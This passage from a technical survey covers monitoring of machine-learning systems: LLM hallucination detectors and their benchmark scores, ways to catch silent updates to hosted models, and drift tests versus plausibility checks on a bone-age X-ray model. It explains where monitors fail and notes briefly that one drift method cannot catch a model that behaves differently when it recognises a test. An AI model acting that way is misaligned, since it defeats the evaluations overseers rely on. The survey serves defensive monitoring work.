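| Repeated answers | "60 days", when most new answers are "30 days" | "60 days", when every new answer is also "60 days" |
| Source document | "60 days", however often the model repeats it | "30 days", after the shop has cut the period to 14 days but not updated the policy |

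Repeating the question adds no outside knowledge, so it tests only how often the model gives the same answer. If the model answers "60 days" half the time, the chance that five new answers all repeat it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it answers "60 days" 95% of the time, the chance is 77% for five new answers and 46% for 15. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 new answers all have the same meaning as the wrong one, and an agreement check cannot detect such errors.

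*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that methods based on the model's uncertainty missed 50.4% of confabulations, one type of error, in one of its settings. The methods gave their highest scores to cases that the paper labels unknown and doesn't count as hallucinations. A benchmark that mixes these cases with real hallucinations can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

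### A theorem about learning from examples

Training a detector on examples could avoid the need to find a source document for every question. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain premises, success depends on whether the examples include false statements.

- Every statement is either true or false. The set of true statements is one of a countable list of candidate sets, each describing a possible world, and the detector can look up which statements belong to each candidate.
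- The detector sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually.
- The detector can ask whether the language model is able to produce a given statement.
- After each example, the detector guesses whether the model produces any false statements at all. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

According to the theorem, a detector can always succeed if and only if a program could identify the real candidate set using only true statements. This is impossible for most collections of candidates.

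A small example shows why. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can produce all of them. In one candidate world only statement 1 is true, in the next only statements 1 and 2, and so on. In one more candidate world every statement is true, so the model produces falsehoods in every world except that one. If the detector sees statement 1 repeatedly, it must eventually guess that the model produces falsehoods, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The examples then switch to statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then to statement 3, and so on forever. These examples fit the world in which every statement is true. The model produces no falsehoods in that world, but the detector keeps returning to the guess that it does.

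(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each candidate set contains the multiples of one number, and they state that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right set, so detection is possible.)

If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for any countable list of candidates. It only has to check whether the model can produce any of the false statements it has been given so far. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear among the examples. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with errors that experts have labelled.

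The positive result is less useful to the shop than it may seem, because the detector judges everything the model can produce, while the shop needs to judge one answer before the customer reads it. The theorem also sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs and gives no way to tell when its guesses have become reliable. A list of known falsehoods catches "60 days" only if that statement is on the list. A trained detector has to generalise to judge a new statement, and Xu (2025) argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that this merely moves the problem from the language model to the detector, which will also make mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

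### Detectors that use a model's internal activity

Experiments with one popular kind of trained detector support Xu's concern. These detectors use the numbers inside a language model's layers as it processes a question and answer, and many learn from labelled examples which patterns accompany hallucinations. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues fitted several of them to RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied material, and tested them on another dataset, SQuAD (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). The table gives each detector's AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated answers above sound ones, and chance is 0.5.

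| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA (a small neural network) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP (attention and layer changes) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Even the RAGTruth scores are weak evidence that a method detects hallucinations. The dataset combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text answers, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else, and it scored 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP. ReDeEP scored lower on each separate task than it did overall (0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text), apparently because it had learned mostly to recognise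 the task.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer with a different method. In one example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. It picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it links him strongly with Warner Bros. The detector removes influential words, such as the record label's name, and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. If the model then prefers the other answer, its first answer was probably wrong.

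This detector was trained on questions about scientists and applied unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.93 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.61 for SAPLMA. But the new questions had the same form, with two candidates to choose between, so this was an easier test than moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

### Three comparisons from 2026

Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. Some detectors need only the text of one or more answers, some also need the token probabilities, and others need the model's internal activity. The table shows the highest AUROC for each kind of detector with Llama-3.2-3B.

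| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Calling software tools | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Summarising | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

No kind of detector scores highest in every row. The last column has an advantage because it shows the best of eight methods, some of which were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test. Averaged over all methods and tasks, the three kinds scored almost the same with this model, between 0.66 and 0.67. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.58 on average, the lowest of the text-only methods, while three ways of comparing repeated answers scored 0.68 or 0.69. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which answers were hallucinations by comparing them with reference answers, so its mistakes affect all these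 figures.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested detectors on answers that should follow from a supplied document. People labelled the answers in three of the four datasets, including the researchers' own, TRIVIA+. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the repeated answers and as the judge, which decided whether each answer agreed with the document. The fine-tuned detector was a smaller model, Mistral-7B, trained on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the score for flagging every answer.

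| Dataset | Repeated answers | Judge | Fine-tuned detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth (questions) | 0.346 | 0.617 | 0.671 | 0.30 |
| Dolly | 0.667 | 0.651 | not tested | 0.60 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.51 |

On RAGTruth, comparing repeated answers was barely better than flagging everything. The fine-tuned detector's near-perfect score on HaluEval is misleading, because the hallucinations there came from a model instructed to write wrong answers. Such hallucinations are easier to recognise than natural mistakes, much as planted errors were easier for the vehicle monitors to detect. Long documents also made the task harder. On TRIVIA+, the judge's score fell from 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the score for comparing repeated answers fell from 0.74 to 0.51.

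The results of Tong and colleagues suggest why the ranking changes. MiniCheck, which compares claims with evidence, scored 0.99 on questions about scientists when it had their full profiles, but 0.51 on school mathematics problems, where it had no such profiles. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, scored 0.58 on the scientists and 0.79 on the mathematics. Its score may be higher on mathematics because unsteady reasoning tends to give a different result each time, whereas a model can repeat the same false claim about a scientist every time.

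These tests mostly used small models with open weights, partly because detectors that read a model's internal activity cannot run on a model the operator reaches only over the internet. The scores may not hold for the larger models that many companies rent. Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov show that one detector's marking of a false passage can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on how the benchmark marks errors and counts matches.

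### When the model behind the name changes

So far the model, f, has stayed fixed while the world changed. A hosted language model can itself change, so its answers can drift even if customers keep asking the same questions. The shop's staff may edit the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each question. The provider may also alter the model without changing its name or address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including further training, replacement by a smaller model that imitates the original, and quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely.

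*Test Before You Deploy* also describes routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted service. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that monitoring error rates will not reveal a silent update and that operators need to monitor the distribution of outputs instead.

A well-known early study, which *Silent Updates* (2026) cites, also shows how easily a test can misrepresent a change. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all the numbers in the test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and found that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", whatever the number. They also objected to the programming test,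 which counted an answer as a failure if it did not run exactly as written, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The model's behaviour had changed, but the tests did not show that it had become worse at mathematics or programming.

### Fixed test prompts

The simplest way to detect a changed model is to keep asking it the same questions. The shop's engineer could proceed as follows.

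1. Write several hundred test questions with known answers, covering returns, deliveries and other common subjects, and include cases where the right answer is no.
2. Run them several times on the current model to learn how much the results vary by chance.
3. Run them again every night with the same prompt and settings, and record the results for each subject separately.
4. Raise an alarm if the results differ from the reference by more than chance can explain.

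Because the questions stay the same, a change in customers' interests cannot cause an alarm. If the staff edit the prompt, they can run the questions before and after the edit to distinguish its effect from the effect of a change by the provider. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, recommends running such tests continuously rather than only before a release. Its example is a travel assistant that is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first but occasionally fails to do so after an unannounced update. Detecting small changes requires many questions. By the audit formula in the previous section, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 250 answers.

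*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested a set of fixed questions on models deliberately changed by known amounts. Two samples from the same model gave the same reading, within the method's reported margin of error. When the method finds no drift, it also calculates how large a drift it could have missed. The drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it.

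In the experiments, most of the drift disappeared from the results when the model wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before its answer. A shop that tests its assistant with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that affects customers who use it with reasoning off. The method also cannot detect drift in a model that behaves differently when it recognises the test.

Some tests use token probabilities instead of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method in which an operator sends a single token, requests a single token in reply, and tracks the log probabilities that the provider reports. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages out the noise with simple statistics. In controlled experiments, it detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a fraction of the cost of two other methods. But it works only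 if the provider reveals the probabilities, and an alarm shows only that something has changed, which may not affect what the assistant tells customers about sofas if the change is as small as one training step.

### Comparing the meaning of answers

An operator can also look for drift in the answers that customers receive. An embedding model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The operator stores the embeddings of last month's answers and compares them with this month's, using a two-sample test such as MMD. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to a baseline, but does not support this advice with a measured detection rate.

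Such a test should detect when the assistant begins to refuse questions or answer in another language. It is less suited to detecting small factual errors. "You have 30 days to return the sofa" and "You have 60 days to return the sofa" differ by one number, so their embeddings are probably very close, even though the second answer could cost the shop money. A new version that writes longer and friendlier answers could also set off the alarm, even if every fact is right.

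The answers also change when the questions do. If the shop starts selling garden furniture in spring, many answers will be about parasols, and their embeddings will shift even though the model is the same. The engineer can test the embeddings of the questions separately, or apply the embedding test to the answers from the nightly test prompts, which never change.

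## Which failures each kind of monitor detects and misses

The hospital with the bone-age model can run both kinds of monitor on the same 1,000 X-rays a day, so we can calculate how each would respond to a given fault. We assume that the model's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, and that the gap between estimate and actual age, f(x) − a, follows one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.2 years. These assumptions are fairly realistic. In the children whom Somasundaram and colleagues studied, the three models' estimates had standard deviations of 3.8 to 4.0 years, and the gaps had about the spread assumed here, although their average was not zero.

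The plausibility check flags an estimate if the gap exceeds 4 years in either direction. The drift test compares today's 1,000 cases with 1,000 from a reference day and fires if the KS distance is above 0.061. The hospital can run this test on the estimates or on the gaps. The distances below are between the underlying distributions, and the measured distance varies somewhat from day to day.

### Two gross errors a day

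Suppose the model misreads two images a day so badly that its estimates are more than 4 years from the children's ages. For example, it might receive a foot X-ray of a 12-year-old girl and return an age of 4. The check flags both estimates before a doctor uses them. It also flags about 0.9 correct estimates a day, so roughly seven in ten of its alerts are for actual errors.

The drift test has almost no chance of finding these errors. Two cases in 1,000 can change the distribution of the estimates, or of the gaps, by at most 0.002, one thirtieth of the threshold. The threshold would fall to 0.002 only if each window held about 920,000 images, or two and a half years of the hospital's X-rays.

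*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* gives an idea of how common such images are. BoneXpert, a commercial program, rejected 59 of 14,036 images, about four in 1,000, because too few bones passed its internal checks. These images showed abnormal bones, a wrong pose or poor quality. The researchers also looked for errors among accepted images in a set of 8,250 from patients with growth disorders. Three raters reassessed the 121 images on which the software and the original rater differed by at least 1.8 years. The software was off by more than 1.5 years on 6 of them, and the original rater on 72. The true number of large errors may be higher, because nobody re-rated images on which the software and the original rater had made the same mistake.

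The 4-year check works here only because the two estimates are far from the children's ages. If a model instead returned an average age, say 12, for any image it couldn't read, the check would flag only children under 8 or over 16. That would be about 22% of the children whose images it couldn't read, if the average patient is 12 and the gap is unrelated to age.

### A new scanner adds 0.8 years

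Suppose a new scanner produces sharper images, and the model's estimates all rise by 0.8 years. That is almost ten months, well above the average error of the models that Somasundaram and colleagues tested. All of the day's 1,000 estimates are now too high, but the check flags only about 3.9 of them, up from 0.9 before the change. A radiologist who handles the flags one at a time has little reason to suspect the scanner, but someone who counts them would notice sooner, because the weekly total rises from about 6 to 27.

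The drift test does better. The KS distance is about 0.09 on the estimates, which triggers an alert on roughly nine days in ten, and about 0.26 on the gaps, which is more than four times the threshold.

Changes like this do happen. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a manufacturer's update that makes a scanner's images sharper, which suddenly changed the balance between the share of diseased patients the model identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* warns that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse a software update after finding that it harms the AI's performance. BoneXpert measures the sharpness of bone edges because of such changes, and it would have rejected 80 of the 14,036 images above as too sharp.

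The simulation study also considers a hospital that gradually introduces a new scanner while keeping the old one, until each supplies half the images. If only half of the estimates rise by 0.8 years, both distances halve. The distance on the gaps falls to 0.13, still well above the threshold, but the distance on the estimates falls to 0.045, so a test on the estimates would usually miss the fault.

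### A new standard for bone age

Suppose the hospital replaces the Greulich and Pyle atlas with a standard that gives the same children bone ages one year lower on average. The model still follows the atlas, so its estimates are now a year too high on average, a larger error than the scanner caused. Neither monitor detects it, because the X-rays, the estimates and the ages on file haven't changed. The check still flags 0.9 estimates a day, and the drift distances for the estimates and the gaps are both zero. This is concept drift with unchanged inputs, which no method can detect from unlabelled data alone.

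The one-year figure is invented, but standards do disagree. *Discordance among skeletal maturity indicators* explains that atlas users judge the hand as a whole, while those using the Tanner–Whitehouse method score individual bones and convert the scores into an age. Two editions of that method, TW2 and TW3, use different reference data and conversions. When researchers applied both to the same children, the differences between the results varied with age and sex.

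A few new labels would reveal the error. BoneXpert's estimates typically differ from one rater's by about 0.6 years. If the same is true of this model and an expert rates ten X-rays by the new standard, the average error will have a standard error of about 0.2 years, a fifth of a one-year error. The average could mislead if the new standard gives higher ages to young children and lower ages to teenagers, because the errors would partly cancel. Comparing the expert's ratings with the model's estimates within age groups would avoid this.

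*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same blind spot in an experiment. It gradually changed how the correct answer depended on one input and ran common drift tests on both variables at each step. The KS test's p-values stayed well above 0.05 throughout, while the classifier's precision fell substantially. Jensen–Shannon divergence occasionally raised an alert, but it did so even before the change, and larger changes did not produce more alerts.

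The hospital's staff know that they have changed the standard, and they could tell the engineer by email faster than any test could detect the change. But a shop gets no notice when its customers' tastes change.

### More teenagers arrive

A sports clinic opens nearby and sends the hospital more teenagers, so the average patient is a year older. The model is as accurate on their hand images as on anyone else's, but the KS distance on the estimates is about 0.11, so the drift test fires. A test on the images themselves would probably fire too, because older hands look different.

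This harmless change produces a larger distance on the estimates than the faulty scanner did, so an engineer who ranked alarms by size would investigate the teenagers first. The distribution of the gaps stays the same, so the check still flags about 0.9 estimates a day and the drift test on the gaps does not fire.

### Ages recorded in months

Finally, suppose a software update switches the ages in the patient file from years to months. A ten-year-old's age is now recorded as 120, the model correctly estimates ten, and the gap is 110. The check flags almost every image, except perhaps those of babies a few months old. The KS distance on the gaps is close to 1. The model never receives the child's age, so its estimates do not change and the drift test on them does not fire.

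These alarms are a nuisance and, worse, may lead staff to switch the check off. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened at Meta. Engineers received an alert when the share of non-missing values in a column fell by more than 30%. Too many of the alerts were false, so the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. If the hospital did the same, nobody would catch the two gross errors a day.

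A rule that no child can be 120 years old would identify the cause immediately. Some medical software needs such a rule because it uses the recorded age to decide which patients to accept. *Beyond chronological age* describes a commercial bone-age program that rejects children under 3. If such a program read 24 months as 24 years, it would accept a two-year-old.

### The five cases side by side

A KS distance above 0.061 raises an alarm. The last column assumes that an expert labels ten random X-rays.

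| What happens | Is the model wrong? | Estimates flagged per day | KS distance, estimates | KS distance, gaps | Do ten labels reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gross errors a day | On 2 images | 2.9 | at most 0.002 | at most 0.002 | Very rarely (2% chance of including one) |
| Scanner adds 0.8 years | On all images | 3.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 | Yes |
| New standard for bone age | On all images | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
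| More teenagers | No | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | No error to find |
| Ages recorded in months | No | almost 1,000 | 0 | about 1 | No error to find |

No column is correct in every row, but each row has a different pattern of alarms, which can help an engineer find the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tests this idea on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. It runs two monitors at once to distinguish a deteriorating camera from an unfamiliar airport. On average, they raised an alert after 15 images for the camera and 22 for the airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier method. When nothing had changed, they raised no alerts in any 200-image run.

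### One child or one day's images

Each flag from the check identifies one child's X-ray, which a radiologist can reread within minutes. A drift alarm comes only after the day's batch is complete, when doctors may already have used many of the estimates, and it does not show which X-rays to reread.

The check needs a correct age for each child and a rule about how far bone age can differ from it, while the drift test needs only a reference day. The drift test therefore has an advantage when nobody knows the normal value. The average gap between the two ages was several months at Somasundaram and colleagues' hospital in Cincinnati, but they cite a study in which it was almost zero at two South Korean institutions. An engineer who finds an average gap of seven months therefore can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or the local children mature early. A rise from two months to seven would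 be stronger evidence of a fault.

A plausibility flag means that an estimate is improbable given the child's recorded age, so the estimate, the record or the child may be unusual, whereas a drift alarm means that today's cases differ from the reference day's. Naveed and colleagues call monitoring techniques "not interchangeable" because their alarms mean different things. The size of a drift also poorly predicts how much it harms the model. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed database lookup can empty a whole group of columns with little effect on a model, while slightly out-of-date values in another column can harm it badly.

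### Why the gaps reveal the scanner fault

The drift test on the gaps applies a batch method to a plausibility score. It beats both the ordinary check and the drift test on the estimates when the scanner changes. If a bell curve with standard deviation σ moves by δ, the KS distance is

D = 2Φ(δ / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Only the ratio δ/σ matters. The scanner adds 0.8 years to the estimates and to the gaps alike, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 3.5 years and the gaps only 1.2. Most of the spread in the estimates exists because the patients have different ages, which has nothing to do with the scanner. Subtracting the actual age removes that spread and leaves the fault.

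Comparing the gaps detects much smaller shifts than comparing the estimates. With windows of 1,000 cases, the distance reaches the threshold at a shift of 2.2 months for the gaps and 6.4 months for the estimates. For a shift of 0.8 years to reach the threshold, each window needs about 55 gaps or about 450 estimates. The ordinary check uses the same gaps but discards most of their information, because it records only whether each one is more than 4 years from zero. That limit is 3.3 standard deviations from the centre, so a shift of 0.8 years moves few cases across it.

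*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) turned this principle into a general method. The program searches a table for combinations of columns that hardly vary, even if each column varies a lot by itself. It uses principal component analysis to combine the columns into new, uncorrelated ones and order them by how much they vary. Fariha and colleagues found that the least variable combinations, which analysts usually discard, make the most useful checks.

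For flights, one such combination is arrival time − departure time − duration. A flight that leaves at 14:30, lands at 18:20 and takes 230 minutes gives 0. A flight that leaves at 22:30, lands at 06:10 and takes 458 minutes gives −1,438, because the table has no arrival date. The program gives each flight a score for violating such rules and averages the scores to measure drift in a batch.

The researchers trained a model to predict delays from daytime flights only, then tested it on other flights.

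| Flights tested | Average violation | Average error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 0.02% | 18.9 |
| Mixed | 8.87% | 38.6 |
| Overnight | 27.68% | 80.5 |

The score also worked for single flights. In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, all the flights with high violations had large errors, but only a few with low violations did. The test favoured the method because the researchers chose training data in which the rule always held, and a linear model could come to rely on that rule. The method uses only inputs, so it could not detect a change in what counts as a correct answer or a fault inside the model.

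A score can also reveal small, repeated deviations if the program adds them up. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) does this for robots that plan several actions ahead. Its monitor measures how much successive plans differ, sums the differences over the task, and warns when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs. This catches a robot that jitters slightly at every step, even if no single step is unusual enough to trigger an alarm.

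The same scores can be used to check individual outputs and to detect drift. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) uses the size of each prediction error to decide whether a case is an isolated outlier or part of a sudden or gradual drift. Calculating those errors requires the correct answers, but the hospital could try the same approach with the gaps, which require only the children's ages.

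### When a test on the gaps fails

The test on the gaps still misses the two gross errors and the new standard, and it fires if the hospital records ages in months. It can also fail when the patients change, because the gap depends on the child's real bone age as well as the model's error.

Suppose a growth clinic opens, and one patient in five now has a disorder for which the gap has a standard deviation of 3 years instead of 1.2. The model reads every hand correctly, but the check flags about 37 estimates a day. The KS test is not very sensitive to changes at the extremes, so the KS distance on the gaps is only about 0.04, which is too small to trigger an alert with one day's images. With three days' images in each window, the KS test would probably trigger an alert too.

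Even a change in the ratio of boys to girls can push the distance above the threshold when the model has not changed. For one of Somasundaram and colleagues' models, the average gap was 1.0 month for girls and 5.5 months for boys. If the share of girls rises from 50% to 80%, the average gap falls by 1.3 months. That is too little to detect with 1,000 images, but with 10,000 the distance would exceed the threshold. *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, which compared five AI programs, also reports that the difference between estimated and actual age depends on age and sex. The teenagers in the earlier example therefore leave the gaps unchanged only if the model's average gap is the same at every age.

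A test that pools all patients can miss errors that go in opposite directions. Some programs, including BoneXpert, use separate models for boys and girls. If a fault adds 0.8 years to every boy's estimate and subtracts 0.8 from every girl's, the pooled KS distance on the gaps is only about 0.05, and the test will often miss the fault. Testing 500 boys and 500 girls separately raises the threshold to 0.086 for each group, but the distance in each group rises to 0.26. Separate tests would also prevent false alarms caused by a change in the ratio of boys to girls.

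### Studies that compare the two

Published studies that run a plausibility check and a drift detector on the same failures are hard to find. Fariha and colleagues come close, because they use one score to judge both single cases and whole batches. They compared the score's batch average with other drift detectors on 16 artificial data streams, and report that it followed the true amount of drift in all of them. Another detector missed drift in three streams where individual classes moved but the overall distribution hardly changed, and a third treated noise as drift. This comparison shows which method measures drift best, but not whether a check on single cases would have caught the same failures.

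Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, trained a second model, the student, to copy the main model's predictions, then tested whether the two began to disagree more often. Their disagreement is a weak kind of plausibility score, because the student adds no outside knowledge. On 19 data streams, they compared this method with ordinary KS drift tests on the model's outputs and on its input columns. After each alarm, the program requested new labels and retrained the model. The table gives average ranks among the study's ten methods (lower is better).

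| What triggers retraining | Rank for accuracy | Rank for using few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the student | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Change in outputs, sliding reference | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| Change in outputs, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| Change in any input column | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| None (retrain after every window) | 4.16 | 9.24 |

Of the four kinds of alarm, disagreement with the student led to the fewest label requests but also to the least accurate models. Accuracy looks much better with the input test, but that test fired so often that the model was retrained almost constantly. On bicycle rental data, for example, the model scored 0.02 with the student and with both output tests, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the input test it scored 0.33, but the program had requested labels for 98% of the stream. The input test may have detected a real change,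 but retraining after every window, without any test, used the same share of labels and also gave 0.33.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should use a model's errors or the data directly. *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values* (2019) looks for disagreement between models trained on different parts of the data, to avoid false alarms about changes that leave the predictions accurate. Amoukou and colleagues similarly test predicted errors instead of inputs. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) instead recommends testing the distribution of the data in water networks, where engineers commonly look for leaks by monitoring a model's errors. It argues that a model that is too simple may smooth over a change, and that irrelevant drift may affect the model.

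Both positions are reasonable because the operators want different things. A water company wants to find a leak even if its model still predicts well. The hospital doesn't need an alarm about teenagers whose hands the model reads correctly, so a score related to the model's errors suits it better.

Shankar and colleagues studied monitoring in a working system at Meta, though of inputs rather than outputs. Most models already had rules for individual rows, such as that an age cannot be negative, but corrupted data still caused many problems. Alerts based on changes in distribution produced too many false alarms, especially with thousands of columns. Simple comparisons with the previous day also triggered alarms on ordinary weekends and shopping holidays. Their method groups related columns, calculates several measures of data quality for each day, and compares the results with many past days.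 On data from Instagram, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The study counted a failure as real if a model retrained on that day's data then performed worse, so an alarm about a harmless change counted as false.

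## Combining monitors and acting on alarms

A monitor prevents harm only when a person or program acts on its alarms. The sensible response depends on whether the alarm concerns one output or a whole batch.

### What each alarm permits

When a plausibility check flags an output, the system can withhold that output and release the rest. It can then pass the case to a person, as the hospital does, or switch to a simpler method. For example, the furniture shop's assistant could quote the returns policy instead of answering in its own words. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes.

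Calling a person helps only if that person judges the case independently. In one experiment with mammograms, even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category (cited in Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand). The hospital should therefore ask the radiologist to estimate the bone age before showing the model's estimate.

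A drift alarm instead justifies looking for the cause and collecting some new labels, and the right repair depends on the results. The table applies this to the five bone-age cases from the previous section.

| What happened | First response | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two gross errors a day | A radiologist rereads both images | Keep the images as test cases |
| Scanner adds 0.8 years | Radiologists read all images from that scanner | Correct the estimates, or retrain with labelled images from the scanner |
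| New standard for bone age | Withhold all estimates | Relabel the training images and retrain |
| More teenagers | Label a few images to confirm that the model still works | Choose a new reference window |
| Ages recorded in months | Convert the ages back to years | Fix the software that writes the patient file |

Retraining is a natural fix in only two of the five cases, and it makes some monitors obsolete. A box monitor describes the internal values of one network, so the engineer has to rebuild it after retraining. The drift test on the estimates also needs a new reference window, because a better model may produce a different distribution of estimates for the same children.

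The search for a cause can take days, so the hospital needs a plan for the meantime. Brady and colleagues advise institutions to decide beforehand whom to notify, what those people should do, and how the department will work until they find the cause. The hospital might keep using the estimates with a warning, have radiologists check every one, or switch the model off.

### The order of checks

The hospital could combine its monitors as follows.

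1. Before the model runs, check that the recorded age is possible and that the X-ray shows a hand. If either check fails, staff correct the record or repeat the X-ray.
2. Run the model and compare its estimate with the child's actual age and any earlier bone age.
3. Send flagged cases to a radiologist and release the other estimates.
4. Store every case, including the estimate, the gap from the actual age, any flag and the radiologist's verdict.
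5. Each night, look for missing data and wrong units, then compare the day's gaps and number of flags with the reference.
6. After a drift alarm, read the system logs and label a random sample of cases.
7. Make the repair, test it on stored cases with known answers, and choose a new reference window if necessary.

The simplest checks come first because they can prevent confusing alarms later. If the first step catches ages given in months, the hospital avoids almost 1,000 false flags that day and a false drift alarm that night.

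The stored data must include the estimates that the system withheld. Suppose a fault makes one estimate in ten wrong by more than 4 years, and the plausibility check withholds all of these. A drift test run only on the released estimates would then miss the fault.

### The cost in reviewers' time

Suppose a radiologist needs 3 minutes to reread an X-ray. Under the previous section's assumptions about the gaps, narrowing the margin steeply increases the time spent rereading X-rays because of false alarms.

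| Margin | Correct estimates flagged per day | Radiologist's time on them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.9 | 3 minutes |
| 3 years | 12 | 37 minutes |
| 2 years | 96 | 4.8 hours |

A narrower margin is worth the extra rereading time only if it catches enough additional errors. Suppose each missed error later takes up an hour of staff time because the child has to come back. Rereading each flagged X-ray for 3 minutes then saves time overall if at least one flag in 20 is a real error. Narrowing the margin from 4 years to 3 adds about 11.5 false alarms a day, so it has to catch at least 0.6 more errors a day. Narrowing it from 3 years to 2 adds about 83 false alarms a day, so it has to catch more than four additional errors a day. A narrower margin is easier to justify if a missed error delays the treatment of a hormonal disorder, because that is much worse than losing an hour of staff time.

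False drift alarms are rarer than false plausibility alarms, but each one can take much longer to resolve. A single daily drift test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year. If the hospital labels 250 X-rays in response to each, that takes 12.5 hours per alarm, or almost 230 hours a year. The plausibility check with its 4-year margin raises over 300 false alarms a year, but resolving them takes only about 16 hours in total.

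The hospital can reduce the work caused by drift alarms by labelling ten X-rays first, which takes half an hour. Ten X-rays would be enough to confirm the scanner fault but usually too few to reveal occasional errors, so the engineer still has to decide when to label more.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray programs at two British hospital trusts. At one trust, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 images a day would have 87 to review, which would take over 4 hours at 3 minutes each.

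The researchers largely determined this rate when they set the threshold. They resampled the images 1,000 times, found the score that 10% of images exceeded in each sample, and chose a threshold near the top of those 1,000 scores. This method flags slightly fewer than one image in ten even if every image is good. The researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues, mostly poor positioning, though their breakdown of causes covers only 66 of the 78. They did not test whether the AI programs made more errors on the flagged images, so the 90% does not measure how often a flagged image leads to a model error.

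### A fallback with a verified safety layer

A car can't withhold a steering decision and wait for a person, so it needs an automatic fallback. In a Simplex design, a simple program that engineers can verify watches over a complex one that they can't. An earlier version for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex, uses a geometric method to find obstacles in LiDAR data. Under stated conditions, the method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

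y ≥ kx + b,

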